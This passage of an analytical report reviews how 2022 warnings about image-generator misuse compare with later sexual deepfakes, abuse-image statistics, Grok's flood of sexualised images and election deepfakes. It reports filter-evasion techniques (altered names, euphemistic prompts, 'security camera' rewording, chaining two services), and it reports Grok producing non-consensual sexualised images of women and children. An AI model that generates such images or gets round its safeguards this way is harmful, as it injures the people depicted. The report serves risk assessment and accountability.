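| Abuse images in training data, from other companies | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | more than 7,000 |
| Users uploading a file and a written prompt to try to make such images | more than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering an abuse image through AI, without a written prompt | more than 145,000 |
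| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | more than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | more than 133,000 |

About three quarters of the reports came from companies checking their training data. Amazon was looking for known photographs of real abuse to remove them, as Stable Diffusion's developers should have done with LAION-5B. About 182,000 reports, or 12% of the total, concerned people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made abuse images.

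The CyberTipline's form had a single box marked "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that some companies ticked it for a generated image and others for a forbidden prompt or a real photograph in training data. Amazon ticked it 380,000 times in the first half of 2025, yet told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had also set its scanner to flag anything that might match a known abuse image, so many of the reports were false alarms. For six months, journalists and politicians had cited the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse.

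The figure for 2024 may have the same flaw. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. If it ticked the box on all of them, they made up 46% of the 67,000, and the remaining reports increased about eightfold over 2023, rather than fourteenfold. Part of that increase would still reflect more companies offering AI services and learning to report.

EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) quotes a lower total from Childlight, a child safety institute. That total is roughly what remains after subtracting Amazon's reports. It is a better number to quote, though AI's role is unclear in a third of the reports it includes.

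Companies also miss AI-generated material. They marked just over 11,000 individual images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000. The staff's count is the most useful of NCMEC's figures because it covers actual files that people checked. It is also large enough to show that the problem is serious without relying on the 1.1 million reports from Amazon.

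### How the 2022 warnings compare

OpenAI did well on the first of the five tests, predicting the kind of harm. It had listed explicit content and harassment among its main concerns, and both followed. This is limited evidence of skill, since sexual deepfakes were already common.

OpenAI was also right that sexual images would harm women in particular. It did not single out women outside public life, or schoolchildren, as likely victims. This was a real omission, because most of the women targeted through the Telegram bot in 2020 had been private individuals. Nor did OpenAI identify pupils as likely perpetrators. Its general term "users" included them, but a head teacher who read the document in April 2022 would have had no reason to expect pupils to make sexual images.

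OpenAI partly predicted how this misuse would happen. It warned that editing real photographs would become easier and that people would use this to harass others, which is much the same as what nudification apps do. It did not foresee that hobbyists would publish thousands of models of named women, or that businesses selling fake nudes would draw millions of visitors a month. Its most detailed warning, about harmless words that slip past a prompt filter, hardly mattered for a model whose users could remove the filter.

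The warnings gave no scale or date, so they can't be credited with predicting either. Forecasting the scale would have required judging whether someone would openly release a comparable model, which was the largest uncertainty. A few determined people might have evaded the filters while a company controlled the weights, but once the weights were public, one skilled person could serve thousands of unskilled ones.

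In December 2023, Lakatos wrote that the spread of the apps would "very likely" lead to more harassment, sexual blackmail and abuse images of children. This was a safe prediction by then, because the IWF had been monitoring AI-generated abuse images for most of that year.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Defenders of open release can reply that Stable Diffusion did not create this abuse. DeepNude appeared in 2019, the Telegram bot was making fake nude images of women in 2020, and the method behind Stable Diffusion had been public since December 2021. If Stability AI had kept its weights private, another developer might have published something similar a few months later.

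The available statistics can't settle this, because most of them don't cover the year before Stable Diffusion was released. NCMEC started tracking AI-related reports in January 2023, the IWF started at about the same time, and Civitai did not exist until November 2022.

ActiveFence, a company that sells online safety services, found that sexually explicit deepfake images increased by 87% from 2022 to 2023, according to Hawkins and colleagues. This is slower than the growth in deepfake videos that Deeptrace measured in 2019, which would have nearly tripled the number in a year. The two companies counted different things, but the comparison does not support the idea that the overall volume suddenly accelerated. ActiveFence found a much larger change in who was targeted. According to Kamachee and colleagues, online discussions about making such images of private individuals rose by 400%. Both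 increases are measured from 2022, when Stable Diffusion was already available for four months.

The older tools also had limits. Kamachee and colleagues say they required skill, worked slowly or produced unconvincing pictures. The Telegram bot was an exception, and it could already undress someone in an existing photograph, so open diffusion models mostly made that service cheaper and better. They contributed more to the other form of abuse, in which a user trains a model on pictures of one woman and can then make as many new ones as they want.

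People who built such models depended heavily on Stability AI's work. Of the 22,135 entries in Wang and colleagues' study that disclosed their origin, 79% came from Stable Diffusion itself or from two families of models descended from a later version of it. The company's decision therefore mattered in practice, but it may not have been necessary, because the same people might have adapted someone else's model. Four months after the release of Flux, another company's open model, models of identifiable people made up 44% of the small add-on models for it on Civitai. Users will evidently move to a new open model quickly if it is good enough.

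The reply is therefore more convincing as a claim about the long run than as a defence of how Stability AI released this model. Somebody would probably have released a capable open model eventually, and fake nudes were already spreading. But the company could have removed sexual images from the training data first, as OpenAI had done. Experiments by Friedrich and colleagues indicate that this would have reduced nudity without eliminating it, and that later fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. Even so, hobbyists would have had to teach the model to draw naked bodies before they could add anyone's face, and in the autumn of 2022 few of them had the money or skill to do that well.

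## Did keeping models on company services prevent sexual misuse?

A company that hosts its own model can quickly tighten the filters and close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. Stability AI gave up both powers over Stable Diffusion when it published the weights. OpenAI kept them, expecting them to limit misuse. Reported misuse has since varied widely across three hosted services. Nobody has documented large-scale sexual abuse with DALL-E 2. Journalists linked Microsoft Designer to a scandal about one celebrity. Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, produced millions of sexualised images in less than two weeks.

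### DALL-E 2

Kamachee and colleagues looked for large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make NCII and found none. They also listed the obstacles OpenAI had put in place. OpenAI filtered the training data, blocked explicit words and celebrities' names in prompts, and checked finished images. Users had to register with a verified email address and state what they wanted the model for. Someone who wanted a fake nude of an actress therefore had to get past several checks, using an account that OpenAI could suspend and a model trained on few images of naked bodies.

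From September 2022, DALL-E 2 users could upload and edit photographs of real faces. In principle, this gave them the ability that Grok users later misused to make sexual images. No widespread abuse of DALL-E 2 became visible, but people could already use Stable Diffusion instead.

### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. The Verge reported that one post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account that posted it. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members shared fake sexual images of women and recommended Microsoft Designer, a free design tool that used DALL-E 3.

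Designer rejected some plain requests for celebrities, but members of the group got round this by altering the names. They also described sexual scenes through objects and colours instead of sexual terms. OpenAI had warned of this weakness in 2022, and 4chan users had exploited it in Bing less than four months before the Swift images appeared. In December 2023, a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, had told Microsoft and OpenAI that he had found a way past DALL-E 3's safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had investigated and that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

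Microsoft said it could not reproduce the explicit images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters, but it strengthened its prompt filter. The link to Designer therefore depends on what journalists saw in the group, and Microsoft never confirmed that link. X blocked searches for Swift's name for a few days. Microsoft could change its own tool but could not remove the images from another company's network.

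The method worked on Swift because the model had learned her face from its training data. It would not have worked on a classmate or a neighbour, whose name the model could not have linked to a face. A few pictures of Swift reached a huge audience, but Designer did not give people an easy way to make fake nudes of anyone they chose.

### A warning about Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok and owned X at the time. On 4 August 2025, it released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity. A journalist from The Verge obtained topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity.

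Ten days after the launch, 15 campaign groups asked American authorities to investigate. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's “Grok Imagine”* (2025) reported that the spicy mode was not yet available for uploaded photographs of real people. The groups warned that xAI could lift this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

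This prediction was better than most of those from 2022. The groups identified the harm, the victims, and the decision that would cause it. They gave no date, and "torrent" is vague, though it does imply widespread harm rather than a few isolated cases.

The limit disappeared, though not quite in the way they had imagined. According to Virginia's later lawsuit, image generation and editing became available to all Grok users in December 2025. People could reply to someone's photograph on X, ask Grok's account to alter it, and receive the result in the same public thread. *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) contrasted this with the August product, a separate app that had some obstacles to using real photographs.

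Requests for Grok to undress people increased through December. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

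### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

Three groups measured the flood of sexualized images from Grok in January. AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on 5 January. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times published their own estimate on 22 January, alongside one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. Later, in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied what people were still making in February and March.

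| Source | Material examined | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 images | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, chosen at random | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |
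| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of a real person that Grok fulfilled | 2.9% to 3.1% |

The January estimates agree fairly well, considering that they covered different days and counted different things. The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and its reporters then checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in that sample were sexualized, and that CCDH applied this proportion to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made.

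CCDH's figure of 3 million is not a count of NCII, because it includes pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not they had consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would have qualified. Still, most of the pictures probably showed people who had not agreed to them, because AI Forensics found a similar share of undressed people in its sample, and 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

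The figure for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further error. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure includes fully dressed children.

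Conger and colleagues compared the lowest total with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Even by that total, Grok's account had posted about 40 times as many items in nine days, though a still picture takes less work than a video.

X had tightened its rules by the spring, but the 3% found then is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which someone had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok appeared to comply, and a researcher confirmed 1,526 of them. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The team could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for breaking its rules, so the true rate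 could be somewhat higher.

Only 839 users were behind the confirmed cases, and nine of them accounted for a fifth. X could have closed those nine accounts.

Fontana and colleagues also classified the victims. About 81% appeared to be women, and about 23% were private individuals. The second figure is unreliable because the AI model that sorted people into private individuals, celebrities and other groups was right only 52% of the time. But the study leaves little doubt that people used Grok to target women who were not famous, which would have been difficult with the Swift method.

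### What the company did

The first apologies came from Grok's account, which posted on 28 December that it had generated sexualised images of two young girls. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a further post, which read "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Because the chatbot generated these posts, they are poor evidence of what the company's staff knew or were doing. On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

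Five days later, on 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users (AI Forensics dates this to 9 January). On 14 or 15 January, it announced that nobody could use Grok's account anymore to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity.

Critics objected that the first change let X make money from the abuse instead of ending it. Paying users could indeed carry on, but the change probably still prevented a lot of harm. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), verified users had made 22% of the images before the change. If they had gone on making the same number, the total would have fallen by 78%.

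AI Forensics also found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This is the best evidence that X could control what Grok's account produced, because AI Forensics measured both periods the same way. X took about two weeks from the start of the flood of images to bring the share down.

The control was partial because X chose where to apply it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from the app and website and found that the great majority contained nudity or sexual activity, some of it far more explicit than anything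 on X. AI Forensics did not explain how it chose the conversations, so they may not be typical.

Removing existing images was harder. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the images of children CCDH had found were still on X a week or more after someone flagged them.

*xAI Sues Grok User For Generating Nonconsensual Sexualized Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that xAI sued a man in July 2026 over sexualised images of adults and children that he had made with Grok. The suit is consistent with Musk's position in January and with xAI's terms of service, which make users responsible for what they generate. It also illustrates an advantage of hosting, since the company can sometimes identify a user who would have been anonymous with a downloaded model, although a lawsuit six months later does little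 to help the people in the images.

### Had anyone assessed the risk?

xAI does not appear to have published a risk assessment of Grok's image editing before releasing it on X. The nearest equivalent is the annual report that X must write under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. In the August 2025 report, X (2025) wrote that all its products went through safety checks before deployment, and that its controls reduced most risks to a low or medium level.

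In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The latest covers the year to June 2025, before Grok Imagine existed. But Grok had been part of X since December 2024, so the company had reason to consider what the chatbot might later be able to do.

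The safeguards X relied on were also suited to finding copies of existing images. AI Forensics notes that X compared images with a list of digital fingerprints, called hashes, to recognise known abuse material. A newly generated picture is not on any such list. The low rating may have been reasonable for copies of old photographs, but it was not reasonable for a service about to create new images.

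On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), it is also checking whether X submitted a special risk report before deployment, as the law requires for features that could greatly change the platform's risks. X may have written one without submitting it. The Commission's case was still open in early December 2026. Ofcom, the British regulator, began its own investigation on 12 January and was still issuing updates in October (Ofcom, 2026). Neither regulator had announced a finding against X over Grok.

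Internal documents reported by the Washington Post suggest that few people were available to do such an assessment. Vergnolle writes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025.

### The American lawsuits

In January 2026, 35 attorneys general from American states and territories wrote to xAI. They demanded that it remove the images, act against users who had made illegal ones, and let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their posts, according to the Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon, which had signed the letter, sued separately on 23 November.

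No court has yet tested the allegations in these suits. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a struggling product, making weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". It quotes Grok's published instructions, which told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and not to treat words like "girl" as necessarily meaning a child. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order to stop the companies breaking the law again.

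Virginia also alleges that X misled the public when it announced its new limits in January, because people could still make such images through the app and website. Conger and colleagues had found at the time that this was still possible. X's promise concerned Grok's account on X, so whether the announcement was deceptive depends on how a court reads it.

The companies did not respond to reporters' questions about the two suits on the day the states filed them. Their public position is still the one they took in January, that they do not tolerate such material and that users are responsible for what they make.

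Both states rely heavily on press investigations, so their suits add little independent evidence about the number of images. The suits could be more useful if a trial brings out internal documents showing what xAI's staff expected before December. On 6 January, X's head of product boasted of the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images, and his statement does not show that anyone planned the surge in images.

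### Why the three services differed

The services differed in several ways at once:

| | DALL-E 2 | Microsoft Designer | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user had to do | Get past several checks | Reword the prompt | Ask plainly |
| Who could easily be a victim | Nobody | Celebrities whose faces the model knew | Anyone with a photograph on X |
| Where the image appeared | On the user's screen | On the user's screen | In a public thread |
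| Documented result | No large-scale abuse | A few images with tens of millions of views | Millions of images |

Weak filters explain much of the contrast. AI Forensics found that Grok's users did not need tricks. Even a company that blocks only the plainest requests will stop people acting on a whim, and much of the misuse consisted of casual one-line requests. However, Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of 43 incidents, which found that some users tried to evade Grok's safeguards with substitute words.

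Photo editing let Grok's users target people the model did not already recognise. It cannot fully explain the sexual misuse, because DALL-E 2 also accepted photos of real faces for a time.

Generating images in public threads reduced the effort abuse took and increased the number of people who saw it. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that someone previously had to take: find a tool, get a photograph, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere. On X, a user could do all four with a single reply. The victim and her followers often saw the result, and other users could copy the request. This probably explains why the practice spread so quickly, but xAI introduced photo editing at the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects.

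These were all commercial choices. OpenAI accepted a less capable product to avoid sexual images, while xAI used its spicy mode to advertise its willingness to make them. That advertising was public, so xAI's choice was clearly commercial whether or not Virginia's account of the motive is right.

Before release, a few testers with ordinary photographs could have found within hours that Grok's model would undress a stranger when asked, which would have been reason enough to delay the launch. But such a test measures only how often a request succeeds, and the number of abusive images also depends on how many people make the request. After Musk's post, many more people did, and Grok's output rose 14-fold without any known change to the model. An assessor who tested the same model on 30 December and again on 1 January would have recorded much the same success rate.

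To predict the difference between the three services, an assessor would have had to study the product around the model, including who could upload photographs and where the results appeared, and judge whether the company would keep its limits in place. The campaigners did roughly this in August 2025, with no more access to the model than any customer had. They based their warning on one missing menu option and Musk's record of removing safeguards.

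## Did generated images disrupt elections as feared?

OpenAI had also warned in 2022 that people would use realistic pictures for disinformation. By 2024, when some 50 countries held competitive national elections, many people shared this fear. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center poll in which 57% of Americans were very or extremely concerned that organisations would use AI to spread fake or misleading information during the campaign. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts had warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud.

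The fear was that people would make realistic false images cheaply and in bulk, and that these would reach many voters and mislead enough of them to affect an election result. This raises four questions: whether the models could make such images, whether people made them, whether many voters saw them, and whether they changed anyone's beliefs or vote. People often treat evidence on one question as an answer to another. For example, a test may show that a model will draw ballots in a dumpster, but not that anyone outside the test has asked for such a picture or that a voter believed it.

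### Could the models make such images?

Researchers at CCDH (2024), the non-profit that later measured Grok's output, wrote 40 prompts about the American presidential election in early 2024 and tried them on four services. Half of the prompts put Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as a hospital bed or a jail cell. The other half asked for images that looked like evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. They first tried the prompts in plain form, then reworded them to get around the filters. They counted an image as a success if it matched the prompt's basic idea and at least two of three researchers found it both realistic and potentially misleading.

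| Service | Candidates (20 prompts) | Voting (20 prompts) | All 40 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Microsoft Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

(The 30% for DreamStudio and the 24% for all four services follow from the other figures.)

ChatGPT and Image Creator both used DALL-E 3, and neither produced a misleading picture of a candidate, which fits OpenAI's tests with public figures. They were much worse at blocking misleading pictures about voting. A filter can look for a candidate's name or face, but a picture of paper forms in a dumpster is harmless until someone posts it with a caption about stolen votes.

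ChatGPT made no realistic images from the plain prompts, only from reworded ones. One reworded prompt asked for a grainy security camera image of a dumpster holding forms with filled-in circles, without using the word "ballot". Asking for the look of security camera footage still worked about five months after OpenAI reported, in October 2023, that its testers could use it to get past refusals or make a picture more believable.

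DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service, rarely refused a request. It scored only 35% mainly because many of its pictures contained obvious errors. Midjourney later promised to block pictures of the presidential candidates Biden and Trump, but CCDH's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) found that it still made misleading images of them in 50% of tests.

CCDH's researchers chose prompts that would produce damaging images if they worked. Greene and colleagues wanted prompts closer to everyday political news, so they turned 200 headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts. They sent all 400 to three companies every week from August to November 2024. OpenAI blocked 17% of requests and Stability AI blocked 15%. StarryAI, which offered a fine-tuned version of an open Stable Diffusion model, blocked none.

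OpenAI also rewrote the prompts it accepted. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten prompts did. A request for Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, became a request for an anonymous white male politician. Rewriting prompts probably did more than blocking them to stop people from making fakes of real candidates.

Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, then suddenly blocked about 64% of the prompts, including 96% of those about people on the presidential tickets. A test of its service in mid-October would therefore have given the wrong picture of election week. It loosened its restrictions again two weeks after the election. OpenAI's blocking was inconsistent across wordings. When it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a slightly reworded version only 25% of the time. Greene and colleagues measured blocking and rewriting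 but did not judge the pictures, so the study does not show how many convincing fakes the services produced.

Two years later the models had improved a great deal. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Every tool produced convincing false election content, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The fakes included a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. OpenAI's testers had found DALL-E 3 poor at forging official documents in 2023, but by 2026 that weakness no longer limited misuse.

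The center repeated its image prompts in October 2026 and found that some safeguards had become stricter and others looser. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. When the researchers asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then gave that picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to put the ballots back, which it did, exposing a weakness that a company would not find by testing only its own service.

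### Did people make them?

Many people tried to make pictures of candidates. Greene and colleagues note that OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests to depict people on the two main presidential tickets in the month before the 2024 election, or roughly 8,000 a day. But the filter would have refused a birthday card with Trump on it as well as a fake arrest photograph, so the figure doesn't show how many people meant to deceive anyone. It also doesn't show how many then used another service.

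Midjourney users made such pictures openly, since other paying users could see most prompts. CCDH found requests for a paparazzi photo of Trump's arrest and a realistic picture of Biden giving a million dollars to Israel's prime minister. The purpose of these requests is also unknown.

In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen any evidence of large-scale misuse" of DALL-E 2 for misinformation or disinformation over the past year. It added that some of its concerns "may hit inflection points" as images became more photorealistic.

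OpenAI's statement is evidence that its own service was not a major source of disinformation, but it provides little evidence about image generators in general. OpenAI could see people's prompts and the pictures they received, but not what they did with the pictures. In the same document, it said it was still developing ways to detect whether DALL-E 3 had made an image. It did not define "large-scale", and DALL-E 2 had refused political prompts from the start, which gave propagandists a good reason to use other generators.

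Outside researchers have counted the fakes that journalists and others noticed in 2024. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports the largest international count, by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) studied only the United States in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* and found that deepfake activity rose sharply before key election events.

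| Collected by | Elections covered | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Worldwide, 2024 | Known uses of AI for political content | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | Worldwide, 2024 | Deepfakes related to elections | 133 |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | 50 countries, 2024 | Deepfake election disinformation | 215 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | United States, May to December 2024 | Deepfakes on social media | 231 |

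The study of one country found more deepfakes than the panel found in 50 countries, an average of about four per country. The definitions differ, but the gap also suggests that the worldwide lists missed many cases. The lists also include video and audio, so text-to-image models account for only part of each total. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would still be much smaller than people had feared.

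In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's collection. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, apparently to improve their material in 19 of those. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice used a copy of it to read his typed messages to voters.

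Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, making the same fake without AI, for instance by hiring a Photoshop expert or an actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, in which "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 election. Cheap fakes are deceptions made with ordinary methods, such as slowing down a speech so that the speaker sounds drunk.

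This weakens the claim that AI made political deception newly affordable, since a campaign or a foreign government can easily afford a few hundred dollars. The saving matters more to a teenager, a lone partisan, or anyone who wants a thousand different fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's comparison applies best to the individual fakes that became known.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another reason why so few creators tried to deceive. It found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because this lowers their legal and reputational risks. In Indonesia, for example, an official of the Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsed the party's candidates, according to NPR. The video could work as propaganda even if no one believed Suharto was alive.

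### Did many voters see them?

Some fakes reached large audiences. In 2023, Florida governor Ron DeSantis's campaign for the Republican nomination shared generated pictures of his rival Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official. In 2024, Trump shared pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some of the pictures of fans were AI-generated, but at least one showed a real supporter.

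View counts don't show how many people mistook a generated image for a photograph. CCDH followed one generated picture of Trump at a cookout, which received up to 369,500 views in posts without a fact check. An account that described itself as a parody had apparently shared it first. The views presumably include both people who thought the picture was real and people who understood the joke.

CCDH also measured Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write for misleading posts. It reported that the number of notes mentioning AI grew by an average of 130% a month between January 2023 and January 2024. The growth can't have been steady, since 130% a month for a year would multiply the number by about 22,000. A few jumps from a very low starting point must have raised the average. The figure shows that AI became a more common subject of corrections, but it doesn't measure how many people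 saw AI-generated images.

The most famous election deepfake of 2024 was an audio recording. The perpetrator used a robocall imitating Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Because the call involved no generated images, it is not evidence that forecasts about the misuse of DALL-E 2 were correct.

### Did they change beliefs or votes?

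The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the 2024 European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. CIVICUS writes that Meta also saw far less use of deepfakes than expected in covert influence campaigns on its platforms. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes a general consensus that people did not widely use AI to deceive American voters that year. Brookings bases this partly on an archive of examples that people submitted, and calls such evidence only a glimpse.

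Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even a large supply of fakes would have changed few minds. They say people seek out false stories that fit what they already believe, so a fake mostly reaches voters who agree with it. Crude fakes succeed because a partisan who wants to believe that the other side steals ballots does not need a good picture. Opponents will distrust even an excellent fake. The argument is less convincing for undecided voters, or for claims unrelated to party loyalty, such as a false notice that a polling station has closed.

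Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reported on an experiment in which a label disclosing the use of AI in a political ad hurt the candidate who had used it. Viewers thought less of candidates from their own party or with no party, but not necessarily of those from the opposing party. The effect was small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. The experiment tested labels rather than believable fakes, so it does not settle whether generated images disrupted elections.

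An effect large enough to decide a close election can be too small to detect. If a fake changed the vote of one person in a thousand, it would change 5,000 votes in a state with five million voters. To detect that effect reliably in an experiment, researchers would need about four million people who saw the fake and four million who did not. No study of an actual fake comes near this size. The studies from 2024 are good evidence against a large effect, but they can't exclude a small one.

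### The midterms of 2026

American campaigns used far more AI in the November 2026 congressional elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May. By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). The group looked for AI disclaimers, press reports and tell-tale visuals, and considers its total an undercount. By late October the number had passed 200 (Dale Leal, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, 2026).

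Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a much higher final total, more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. That implies spending of about $60,000 at most in 2024, which is so low that trackers may have missed many of that cycle's ads. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the 2026 ads by this count, compared with about 80% in the mid-October figure reported by Amos (2026) in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*.

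These totals measure how much campaigns paid to show the ads, not how much deception took place. The ads range from ordinary material with some AI visuals to full deepfakes. In April a Republican group ran an ad in which a lifelike copy of Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, lingered at a birthday party and stole a noisemaker. Few viewers can have mistaken it for real footage. Shuham (2026), in *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*, noted that campaigns could now make such ads quickly and inexpensively.

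An ad about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, came closer to what people had feared. For the ad, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee generated a video of him appearing to read aloud from social media posts he had written years before. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner, in a font that was easy to miss. A viewer could easily have believed that Talarico had recorded the video.

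Other ads carried no label. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute this to uneven state laws, and no federal law required labels. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones considered it ethical to produce an entire ad with AI without telling the public. That difference is too small to explain why Republican groups made so many more of the ads.

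Talarico was among the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, and he won. Republicans lost heavily overall. These results make it hard to claim that AI ads are decisive, but they don't show that the ads had no effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists were still learning to use the technology and had much left to try.

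The spending also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, made before 2024, that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. By early September, campaigns had spent an average of almost $490,000 to show voters each AI ad the Wesleyan group had found.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them, as Ahmed describes. The campaign succeeded in spreading deceptive AI content, but it depended on written articles and trusting editors, which OpenAI's 2022 warning about pictures did not cover.

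### Was the warning right in some other way?

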